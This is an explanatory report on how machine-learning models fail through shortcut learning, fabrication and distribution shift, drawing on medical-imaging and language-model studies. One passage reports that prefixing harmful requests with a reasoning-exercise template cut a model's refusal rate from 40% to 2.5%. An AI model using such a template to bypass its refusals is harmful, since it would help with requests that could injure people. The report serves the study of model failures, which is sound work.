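# Shortcut learning, fabrication and distribution shift: how AI systems fail and how each failure is detected

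## What are the three failures, and how can they be told apart?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which developers fit a program's rules to examples instead of writing them by hand. The resulting program, called a model, takes an input such as a photograph, a chest scan or a question and returns a label, a probability or a passage of text. Developers judge a model mostly by its score on test examples, but models with excellent scores still go wrong in use, and three kinds of failure recur. Some models rely on a shortcut, a cue that only happened to accompany the right answer in training. Some produce fabrications, which are false statements that sound right. Many lose accuracy under distribution shift, when their inputs come to differ from the ones they learned from. These failures often occur together, so it is easy to mistake one for another and apply the wrong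 remedy.

### Fitting and testing a model

A model contains adjustable numbers, its parameters, often billions of them. To train it, developers collect n pairs of an input x and a correct output y. They choose a loss function, which measures how far the model's output f(x) lies from y, and then adjust the parameters to bring down the average:

average loss = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

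For a language model, y is the next word or piece of a word in a text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The formula does not account for why an answer is right, so training can reinforce any rule that lowers the average loss.

A low training loss doesn't show that a model has learned anything general, because the model can memorise its examples. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, explain that developers therefore usually divide their data into a training set for fitting the parameters, a validation set for monitoring progress, and a held-out test set for the final score. The split is normally random, so the test examples come from the same source as the training examples and are called in-distribution. Data from any other source are out-of-distribution.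 A good held-out score shows that the model has learned something more general than its individual examples, and it predicts performance on further cases from the same source. The score can still be too high, because, as Castro and colleagues point out, teams reuse the same data over many rounds of development and information about the test set leaks into the model.

### An invented case

In this fictional example, a hospital trains a system to read chest scans and write reports, and holds back 1,000 scans for testing. The scans come from two machines. The intensive care machine stamps a small letter in the corner of every image. It took 200 of the scans, and 160 of those patients have pneumonia. The outpatient clinic's machine leaves no mark. It took the other 800, and 40 of those patients have pneumonia. A rule that reports pneumonia whenever the letter appears, regardless of how the lungs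 look, is right about 160 marked scans and 760 unmarked ones, or 92% of the total.

That rule is a **shortcut**, a decision rule that works on the training data but fails where an accidental pattern in those data no longer holds. The letter is a spurious feature because it only happened to accompany the answer in training, while the state of the lungs is a core feature because it bears on the answer wherever the system is used. If the hospital moves the marked machine to the outpatient clinic, where one patient in twenty has pneumonia, the rule labels every patient ill and is wrong nineteen times in twenty. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar real case, in which a pneumonia detector learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the picture, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia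 rate.

The fictional system also writes that a shadow has grown since the previous examination, though the patient had never had a scan before. This is a **fabrication**, a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Real systems often make this error. In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a medical model on single chest X-rays with their reports, gave it no earlier scans, and searched its output for 33 words and phrases of comparison, such as "unchanged" and "worsened". At least one appeared in 22.9% of the findings sections, which list the observations, and in 43.8% of the impressions, which interpret them. The true rates may be lower, because some of these words, such as "increased", can also describe a single image.

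The cause is clearer. Radiologists often compare a scan with the patient's earlier ones in their reports, and a model trained on those reports reproduces the phrasing whether or not an earlier scan exists. An experiment in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) supports this explanation. Deleting sentences that made comparisons from the training reports cut references to earlier scans in the generated reports by 99.8%, but it also lowered a measure of clinical accuracy by 4.0%.

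Finally the hospital replaces both machines. The new images differ in contrast and grain, and the system makes more mistakes. This is **distribution shift**, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Castro and colleagues describe a similar case in brain imaging, where a model is trained on high-resolution research scans of mostly older patients and then used in clinics with weaker scanners and a different mix of ages.

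### Why the held-out test misses them

The test does not reveal the shortcut because the held-out scans have the same letter in the same corner. Geirhos and colleagues reproduced the problem on a small scale by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. At least three rules fit this data: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position. Held-out pictures from the same source follow the same pattern, so a test on them cannot distinguish the rules. The network had learned to use position, and it did no better than random guessing once the shapes appeared elsewhere.

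The trouble with fabrication lies in how tests are scored. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe that most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, such as "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. If two models have the same knowledge, one that always answers will fabricate more and score higher than one that abstains when unsure. Scoring can be even worse for written reports. When the radiologist's report compares two scans, a score based on overlapping words may give the model credit for a comparison it had no means of making.

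The held-out scans all came from the old machines, so they contain no information about the change to new ones. The hospital may not notice the failure afterwards either. Castro and colleagues stress that data in clinical use arrive without correct answers, which makes accuracy hard or impossible to measure.

### Hallucination, confabulation, fabrication

Most of the literature calls fabrications "hallucinations". *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses Merriam-Webster's definition, a "plausible but false or misleading response", and Kalai and colleagues likewise mean plausible falsehoods. But *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Others apply the word to faulty reasoning, departures from a source document, or answers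 that express doubt.

"Confabulation" also has conflicting definitions. The US standards agency NIST, in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), uses it for all false content that a system presents confidently. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), use it only for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they vary with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues, whose paper shares an author (Yarin Gal) with Farquhar's, use the word for nearly the opposite, an error that persists under every rephrasing. They would call the sotorasib mistake a "semantic illusion" because the model can also produce the right answer.

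"Fabrication" avoids most of this because it describes the output and doesn't suggest that the model perceives anything. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of definitions, favours the similar term "fact fabrication". NIST records the objection that "fabrication" also attributes human characteristics to software. The objection is fair, so this report uses the word without implying intent. It uses "confabulation" as Farquhar and colleagues do, for a fabrication whose content changes when someone asks the same question again.

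### Three kinds of distribution shift

Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, p(y) is how often each answer is correct, and p(y|x) is the probability of answer y given input x. The data follow the joint distribution p(x, y), which equals p(x) × p(y|x) and also p(y) × p(x|y). *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines each kind of shift by which of these factors changes.

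| Shift | What changes | What stays | At the fictional hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x), the mix of inputs | p(y\|x) | New machines produce different-looking images |
| Label shift (prevalence shift) | p(y), the mix of answers | p(x\|y) | A winter epidemic triples the share of patients with pneumonia |
| Concept shift | p(y\|x), the right answer for a given input | p(x), in the simplest case | Doctors adopt a stricter definition of pneumonia |

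Covariate shift leaves the right answer for any given image unchanged. *Shift Happens* (2021) notes that it can still hurt any classifier that falls short of the best possible rule, and in practice they all do. Training reduces the average error over the training inputs, so it does little to correct the model's answers for inputs that were rare among them.

In label shift, the proportion of cases with each label changes, while p(x|y), the way cases with a given label look, stays the same. Suppose a certain shadow appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, then out of 1,000 patients, 80 with pneumonia and 90 without it have the shadow, so the shadow means pneumonia 47% of the time. If 30% have pneumonia, the figures are 240 and 70, and the same shadow means pneumonia 77% of the time. The disease looks the same in both cases, but p(y|x)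 has changed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) instead defines label shift with p(y|x) fixed, which departs from the standard definition and does not fit this example. The paper is still right that a simple adjustment of the model's output probabilities can often repair a label shift, but can do serious damage if the real cause is a new scanner.

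Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and answer. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls it the hardest kind of shift, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in that relation. If the distribution of inputs, p(x), stays the same, comparing old and new images will not reveal the change.

### Telling the failures apart

A shortcut concerns the rule a model learned, a fabrication concerns an output, and a shift concerns the data, so confirming each one takes different evidence. A doctor can confirm the fabricated comparison by opening the patient's record and finding no earlier scan. An engineer can confirm the shift in equipment by comparing a batch of new images with a batch of old ones, without running the diagnostic model. Confirming the shortcut requires an experiment on the model, in which an engineer erases the letter from marked scans, or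 pastes it onto unmarked ones, and checks whether the diagnosis changes.

Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, apply this logic to detectors of synthetic speech. A change in recording conditions, such as a telephone codec, degrades almost any detector, so the drop in performance does not show that the detector learned the wrong features. To test for that, they alter a suspected cue and leave the genuine traces of synthesis intact. Adding four seconds of silence or noise to the start or end of a recording disturbed their detectors more than any other type of change, which suggests that the detectors use the stretches without speech as a shortcut. Filtering out bands of frequencies was less conclusive because the filter may also remove real evidence. For the same reason, erasing a letter in the corner of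 a scan is a good way to test whether a model relies on it, while blurring the whole image is not.

A single error can involve all three failures. Suppose that the hospital's new machine stamps its own letter in the same corner, and that a healthy patient comes in for a first scan. The system reports pneumonia, worse than on the previous examination. The images have changed, the rule still goes by the letter, and the previous examination never took place. (The diagnosis is a plausible falsehood too, and so a fabrication on a strict reading; the comparison is the plainer case, because nothing in the input could have supported it.)

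Shortcut learning and distribution shift can also occur separately. If the model judges by the lungs alone and the new images are grainier, so that faint shadows vanish, accuracy falls even though the model uses no shortcut. Adding or erasing letters then makes no difference. The letter rule did harm before any equipment changed, because it missed all 40 outpatients with pneumonia, and the 92% average hid those misses.

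### Calibration, AUROC and probes

Three technical terms recur in work on detecting these failures. **Calibration** means that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In the epidemic described above, the model would no longer be calibrated, because it would still assign the shadow a probability of 47% after the true figure had risen to 77%.

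**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector's suspicion scores separate bad cases from good ones. It is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

A **probe** is a small classifier that developers train to read a property from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, trained one to predict from a language model's final internal state whether its answer was correct. The probe did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the questions it was tested on, because distribution shift affects probes as it does other fitted models.

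## Why do models learn shortcuts?

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues brought a range of known problems together under the name "shortcut learning". Researchers had until then studied them separately, as dataset bias, for example, or as unintended cue learning in animals. (In one case, rats that seemed to tell painted maze walls apart by colour were in fact smelling the paint.)

Geirhos and colleagues explain that a model can learn a shortcut only if the data contain one. Cows usually stand on grass, so grass predicts "cow", and networks have misclassified cows on beaches and labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Training must also lead the model to the shortcut instead of the intended rule, which can happen because nothing in a classifier's training requires it to represent what a cow looks like. Researchers broadly agree on this but disagree about why models so often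 learn the shortcut when a better rule is available.

### A formal definition

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, split a model's input into a core part and a spurious part and define the two by conditional independence. Two quantities are conditionally independent if, once a third is known, learning one gives no further information about the other. With y as the correct answer, the conditions are:

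- in training, p(y | core, spurious) ≠ p(y | core)
- in use, p(y | core, spurious) = p(y | core)

During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but it carries none once the model is in use. Shortcut learning means the model relies on the spurious part.

Their own case concerns optimisation algorithms, which search for the input that gives a function its smallest value. They trained a model on numerical summaries of problems to predict how often one algorithm would beat another. Both algorithms use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the scale without changing the order doesn't affect their behaviour, but it changes many of the summaries. On ordinary test problems, the model explained 85% of the variation in the results (R² = 0.85). On stretched versions of the same problems, R² fell to 0.23, although the right answers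 had not changed. A model restricted to summaries that stretching cannot affect had an R² of 0.45 on both.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, list three other definitions of a shortcut: a feature that fails under distribution shift, a feature with no causal link to the label, and a feature that tiny changes to the input can overturn. They propose a fourth, which compares two features by the model's errors on pairs of examples where the features conflict. This definition is very broad, and they prove that any model with some errors has a shortcut under it. However, the "feature" in the proof is the model's own output, so the theorem does not help an engineer find a cue to remove.

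### A worked example

Suppose a network learns to tell cows from camels by training on equal numbers of each. In 95% of the training images the background matches the animal, with cows on grass and camels on sand. Early in training the network can detect shape only roughly, and classifying by shape gives the right answer 80% of the time on either background. The network is later used where the background matches the animal in only 10% of images.

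| Rule | Training (95% match) | No association (50% match) | In use (10% match) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by background | 95% | 50% | 10% |
| Go by shape, roughly read | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Go by shape, perfectly read | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Combining background with the rough reading of shape does not help. The two clues give different answers on 230 of 1,000 training images. Background is right on 190 of those and shape on 40, so always following the background is most accurate. A model that combines both clues as well as possible in training scores 95% there and 10% in use.

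Tanaka and colleagues' definition fits the middle column exactly, because a background that matches half the time carries no information. At 10%, the background is informative again, but it usually indicates the wrong label, so a model that relies on it does far worse than guessing.

### What gradient descent does with the two clues

Developers train networks by gradient descent. Each step computes how a small change in each parameter would alter the average loss, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The more a parameter affects the loss, the further it moves.

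The smallest model that could do this task has one weight for background and one for shape. It multiplies each clue, coded as +1 for cow and −1 for camel, by its weight and converts the sum into a probability. When both weights are zero, the training loss falls at a rate of 0.45 as the background weight increases and 0.30 as the shape weight increases, so the background weight grows faster from the first step.

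Learning the background then weakens the training signal for shape. Once the background weight has reached its best value, the model gives the right animal a probability of 95% on most images, so these images have little loss left to remove. If the shape weight has not yet moved, the slope of the loss with respect to it is now 0.057, about a fifth of what it was. Background alone lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.20. Adding shape lowers it only a little further, to 0.16, though shape alone would have lowered it from 0.69 to 0.50.

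In a real network, training could improve the reading of shape beyond 80%, but the improvement depends on the same weakened slope. Half of what remains of that slope comes from the 5% of images with the wrong background. A network can reduce its loss on those images by learning shape properly or by memorising them one by one.

### Simplicity bias

The example assumed that shape is harder to read than background. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how strongly such differences in difficulty affect training. They measured a feature's complexity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. One piece is enough if all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, while classes that alternate in five bands along a line require four pieces.

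In one of their artificial datasets, one simple (one-cut) feature and many complex (four-cut) features each predicted the label perfectly. Networks of several designs used only the simple feature, even when there were 249 complex ones. Scrambling all the complex features left the networks' predictions unchanged, while scrambling the simple one reduced their accuracy to chance. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks reached 100% accuracy using the complex features, which shows they were capable of learning them.

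In a second experiment, each image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, with zeros always above cars and ones always above trucks. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

The networks relied on a simple feature even when it was less predictive than the complex ones. It allowed 95% accuracy, while each complex feature, now with seven bands, allowed 100%. The networks scored about 95% on test data but at least 98% on training data, so they had fitted most of the remaining training examples in a way that did not carry over to new ones.

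Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the effect for a network with one hidden layer, in which the weights on the complex feature barely move from their random starting values. They hypothesized, but did not establish, that spurious features in real data are usually the simple ones. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the early demonstrations used partly synthetic data because nobody had a general definition of a feature, and supply a definition for networks with one hidden layer.

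### When the core feature is enough

Simplicity bias does not explain shortcut learning when the shortcut and the core feature are equally simple and the core feature alone determines the label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) study this case in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, and they consider it typical of perception tasks. For instance, hair colour in a photograph fully determines whether the label is "blond". Such data contain no spurious feature by Tanaka and colleagues' definition, because nothing else adds information once the hair colour is known, but networks trained on them still learn shortcuts.

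Puli and colleagues reproduced the effect in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Each example had 300 inputs. One was the label itself, coded +1 or −1. Another was a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large. The other 298 were random noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly. On test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, even though it could have classified every example correctly by using only the input that was the label.

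The explanation depends on each example's margin, which is its label multiplied by the model's output. The margin is positive when the model is right and grows with the model's confidence. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification and the one used in the cow example, keeps falling as margins grow and never reaches zero. Earlier work had shown that when some linear rule can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent approaches the max-margin solution, meaning the smallest set of weights (by the sum of their squares) that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

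Keeping weights small favours the shortcut. The shortcut is ten times as large as the core feature, so a weight of 0.1 on it moves the output as far as a weight of 1 on the core feature, and the squared weight is 0.01 instead of 1. However, the shortcut gives the wrong answer on about 100 training examples, which the model must correct by some other means.

The model uses the noise to fit the exceptions, since each of the 100 has a nearly unique pattern across hundreds of random inputs. Weights built from those patterns raise the exceptions' margins in proportion to the number of inputs, while the disturbance to all other examples grows only with its square root. The model can therefore memorise the exceptions with little effect on other examples, and keep using the shortcut for those. The test results fit this account, with accuracy of about 90% where the shortcut agreed with the label and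 about 30% where it did not.

Researchers had often blamed shortcuts on networks having more parameters than training examples. The model here had 300 weights and 1,000 examples, and Puli and colleagues prove that the effect can occur with fewer parameters than examples. Their proof requires exceptions to be rare, noise inputs to be plentiful and the shortcut to be large in scale. The last condition matters most because they chose it to reproduce the common observation that networks learn shortcuts first. The theorem therefore explains why a model sticks with a prominent cue, but not why real shortcuts are prominent.

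### A proof for the XOR problem

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows a nonlinear network throughout training. Each example consists of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same (exclusive or, XOR). Neither number predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a share λ of examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

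The network has two layers, and it trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a batch of examples instead of the full dataset. The proof divides training into stages:

1. Very early, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the neuron's output weight, so that the two reinforce each other.
2. The shortcut weight then grows exponentially. The XOR weights can also grow exponentially, but they start with a push smaller by a factor of √d. With 10,000 inputs, that is a hundred times smaller.
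3. Once the shortcut dominates, most examples have large margins and contribute almost nothing to the gradient. This suppresses the growth of the XOR weights, and the exceptions are too few to reverse it.

As d increases, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and to 0% on the exceptions. This result holds after about as much training as a network of this kind needs to learn XOR without a shortcut. The shortcut therefore stops the network from learning XOR, which it would otherwise have learned by then, rather than just being learned first.

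The theorem applies only if the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as d grows, so it doesn't cover a fixed 5%, as in the cow example. For fixed shares, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified analysis of one neuron, and both suggest that the network can eventually learn XOR. In the simplified analysis, the XOR weights grow at a rate of 2λ(1−λ) × ln((1−λ)/λ), where λ is the share of exceptions. The rate is 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so the network takes much longer to learn XOR when exceptions are rarer. Even after learning XOR, the network keeps the shortcut in a separate set of neurons.

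The proof also does not cover deeper networks, continuous inputs, or competition among several shortcuts. Every batch consists of fresh examples, so the network cannot memorise exceptions as Puli and colleagues' model did. The two results thus describe different causes of the same failure, and both could operate in a real network that trains repeatedly on a fixed dataset.

### Training as a game

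Li and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about SGD using evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population. They treat each training example as a player whose strategy is to strengthen mainly one of two parts of the network, either the part that detects the core feature or the part that detects the shortcut. The player's payoff is the drop in its own loss after an update. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and a few players switch strategies at random.

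The game has two stable outcomes, one in which all examples use the core strategy and one in which all use the shortcut. If the network has learned the shortcut first, the core strategy can have the higher payoff when all examples use it, while the shortcut has the higher payoff against an even mix of the two strategies. Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training on the full dataset at every step leads to the shortcut, while training on small random batches leads to the core feature. Random noise in the images strengthens the shortcut, which is the opposite of the effect of random batches.

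Their experiments used handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and colour matched the class 90% of the time. After training on the full dataset at each step, the examples' gradients still separated by colour, whereas with batches of 128 they separated by digit class. Test accuracy was 98.06% with small batches and 97.10% with the full dataset. The difference is small, but the test data came from the same source as the training set, where a shortcut does little harm.

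The theory makes the strong assumptions that separate core and shortcut parts already exist early in training and that the network is trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy. Taken literally, it also predicts that training on small batches should prevent shortcut learning, but developers nearly always train on small batches and their networks still learn shortcuts. Shah and colleagues searched over batch sizes and other settings and found no improvement in the networks that had settled on the 95% feature. The theory conflicts less with LaBonte and Muthukumar than it appears to, because their theorem requires very large batches, which leave little randomness in each step. Li and colleagues themselves warn that a network that has moved far enough towards the shortcut may not be able to move back.

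### Data, objective or network?

If the data are at fault, breaking the association between the shortcut and the label should remove the problem, but collecting more data of the same kind should not. Geirhos and colleagues observe that very large datasets still contain many shortcuts. Tanaka and colleagues added stretched problems to their training data, which raised R² on stretched test problems from at most 0.28 to at least 0.53 for algorithms that rely on order. Across their experiments, it also lowered R² on the original problems by up to 0.31. We would expect such a drop from the cow example, in which a network that stops using the background falls from 95% to 80% accuracy in training until it gets better at recognizing shape.

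Puli and colleagues attribute shortcut learning to the training objective, which implies that a different loss should help even if the data stay the same. They tried losses that penalise margins above a threshold, so that all examples end up with similar margins. In one test, they used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, most of them on the matching background. Worst-group accuracy, measured on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst, rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, depending on the loss. That supports their explanation, but even with the best loss, the model misclassified about one in five images in the worst group.

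A third view is that models learn shortcuts because of preferences built into networks and their training procedures. This view predicts that models will rely on the simplest useful feature across many datasets, and that a change of design can rule out a shortcut. Shah and colleagues' results fit the first prediction. In support of the second, Geirhos and colleagues note that their star-and-moon network could classify by position only because of its design. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have done so. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) gives further evidence against blaming only the data. It reports that a preference for simplicity can harm some groups even when the dataset is balanced and has no obvious shortcut, because some groups are more complex for the model than others.

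These explanations are compatible, and Geirhos and colleagues list architecture, data, loss and optimisation as joint influences on what a network learns. Which one matters most depends on how well the network could do without the shortcut, which an engineer can measure by removing the shortcut from the training data and retraining. Shah and colleagues' networks then reached 100%, so the original data had allowed a perfect rule that the training procedure missed. Tanaka and colleagues' model reached an R² of only 0.45 without the features that stretching affects, compared with 0.85 with them. Here the shortcut supplied information that the remaining features lacked, so any method that optimised only the score on the original data would have used it.

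## Which shortcuts have been found in real systems?

Erasing the letter from the fictional hospital's scans would show whether the model relied on it. Claims about real systems need similar evidence, and the strength of that evidence varies a lot among the known cases in medical imaging, language and multimodal systems.

### Hospitals and markings in chest X-rays

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals. The study used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% elsewhere. A network trained on the first two collections together reached an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same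 places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Another network identified which of those two collections an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUROC of 0.861.

Those figures show that the cue was available and useful. To test whether the network used it, Zech and colleagues resampled the training data so that the two hospitals had either equal pneumonia rates or rates that differed tenfold. Training with the tenfold difference raised the score on held-out images from the same two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana. A network that relied on the lungs alone would not be expected to improve only on images from the two hospitals.

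DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined networks trained during the pandemic, when developers often took COVID-19 images from one source and healthy ones from another. The networks scored above 0.99 on held-out images and below 0.8 on images from other hospitals. Maps of the most influential pixels highlighted text markers near the image edges and the patients' shoulder position. Such maps are suggestive at best, so the researchers also swapped markers between positive and negative images, and the networks' predictions shifted.

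### Word overlap and sentence structure

Language models had a similar problem with the standard task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answered "yes" whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first. They built a test called HANS, in which the words always overlap but the second sentence follows only half the time. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, then a leading model, was almost always right when the second sentence followed. When the second sentence didn't follow, BERT scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, although it did well on the ordinary test.

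A less obvious cue is the grammatical pattern of a question. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) use the word "templates" for sequences of parts of speech that recur in training text. If questions about geography tend to share a template, a model can take the template as a sign that the answer is a country. In their illustration, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template but no meaning.

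They tested this by giving further training to three sizes of OLMo-2, an openly released family of language models. The 21,606 training examples each linked two names, such as a place and its country, and each subject area had its own template. The wording was neutral (one thing "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" another), so it gave no hint of the subject. The researchers then asked for the same links in altered sentences, using either the subject's own template or one from another subject. These are the shares of correct answers for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters:

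| Change to the sentence | Subject's own template | Another subject's template |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words of the same type | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The model had learned the link between the names, because it could give the right answer in the familiar template. Its accuracy fell by more than half when the template came from another subject. Substituting antonyms reversed or spoiled the sentence's meaning but made almost no difference to accuracy, which shows that structure can override meaning. However, the model usually failed on the nonsense sentences, so the Paris example is more dramatic than the typical result.

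Unfamiliar sentence structure explains only a small part of the drop at 13 billion parameters. The model lost 10 points on paraphrases, whose structure was also absent from training, but 54 points with another subject's template. The evidence is weaker for the smallest model, which scored 0.53 on paraphrases and 0.42 with the wrong template.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not trained themselves. In a test of classifying short texts by sentiment, OLMo-2-7B had an accuracy of 0.85 on in-domain templates and 0.48 on the others after words were replaced with synonyms. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 on both. These gaps are harder to interpret because a template counted as in-domain for a given example if the model had already answered correctly with it, so some difference would appear even if the model were just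 erratic. The researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on the dataset. They did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

The same shortcut can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. OLMo-2-7B refused 40% of a sample of 1,000 harmful requests. When the researchers put a template from a set of reasoning exercises in front of each request, the rate fell to 2.5%. That set contained no refusals, so the model may have associated the template with tasks in which it always complies. Templates from mathematics problems had mixed effects and often raised the refusal rate, so adding text does not by itself explain the drop.

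### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a social media user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home, according to Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The company Opper AI then put the question to 53 models, and only 11 answered correctly on a single try (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). When Opper repeated the question ten times per model, five models were always right and 33 never were, according to the Czech site Cnews.cz (*„Mám jet do myčky autem, nebo jít pěšky?“*). Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% chose to drive.

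A short distance is usually a good reason to walk, so the wrong answer looks like a shortcut based on distance. A wrong answer alone doesn't prove it, though, because a model might not know what a car wash requires. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore measured how the preference changes with distance in seven models whose internal probabilities are open to inspection. After a question about a car wash 100 metres away, they added the word "Final:" and read off the probability of each possible next word:

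s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A score of zero means the two answers are equally likely. At +2.2, walking is nine times as likely as driving, and at −2.4, driving is eleven times as likely as walking. The score detects changes in preference too small to alter the answer, and it involves no random sampling.

The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked about going out for coffee, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. A model that accounted for needing the car at the car wash would have a negative car-wash score at every distance.

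| Model | Average score at 100 m | Shortest tested distance at which it favours driving to the car wash | Same, for coffee | Average difference between the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +13.8 | 1 km | 10 km | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.7 | 200 m | 1 km | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | +12.0 | 500 m | 3 km | −7.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | +5.9 | 2 km | 5 km | −2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.2 | 1 km | 3 km | −2.4 |
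| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.3 | 3 km | never | −2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.4 | 10 m | 500 m | −2.5 |

Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the 100-metre question. Their preference for walking weakened as the distance grew, and they switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The errand stayed the same, so the distance must have caused the change. The errand also had some effect, because at every distance each model's preference for walking was weaker for the car wash than for coffee. But this effect was a roughly constant shift towards driving, which a short distance could outweigh. Masking the distance in the question moved every model towards driving.

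Under this method, GPT-OSS-20B's scores favoured walking to get coffee even when it was 100 kilometres away. This suggests that a score taken before the model writes any reasoning can be a poor guide to the advice it would give.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the exception, preferring driving in all six car-wash phrasings, and in 16 of 18 once questions about a petrol station and a tyre shop were included. Li and colleagues argue that it was right for the wrong reason. Its preference for walking was weak even for coffee 10 metres away (a score of +0.9), so the errand's usual effect was enough to switch its preference to driving, and its car-wash curve still sloped downwards like the others.

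The slope is not conclusive, because a sensible model could be confident about driving to a car wash 100 metres away and even more confident when it is 10 kilometres away, and any two curves that fall with distance will be correlated. The model's written answers are stronger evidence. When GPT-OSS-120B could answer freely, it was right on only 31.7% of questions in which an object had to be at the destination, and in a separate Opper AI test it recommended walking to the car wash.

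A model could also get the car-wash question right through another shortcut, always preferring the more cautious option. To detect this, the researchers wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a small edit, usually a word or two. In one pair, changing a couch to a lamp removes a requirement. People chose the option that the requirement called for in 96.5% of cases where it applied and 9.8% where it did not. The corresponding figures were 100% and 18% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 80% and 39% for Llama 4 Scout. All ten models tested over-applied requirements more often than they missed them, so a test with only car-wash-style questions would have overstated how well they reason about requirements.

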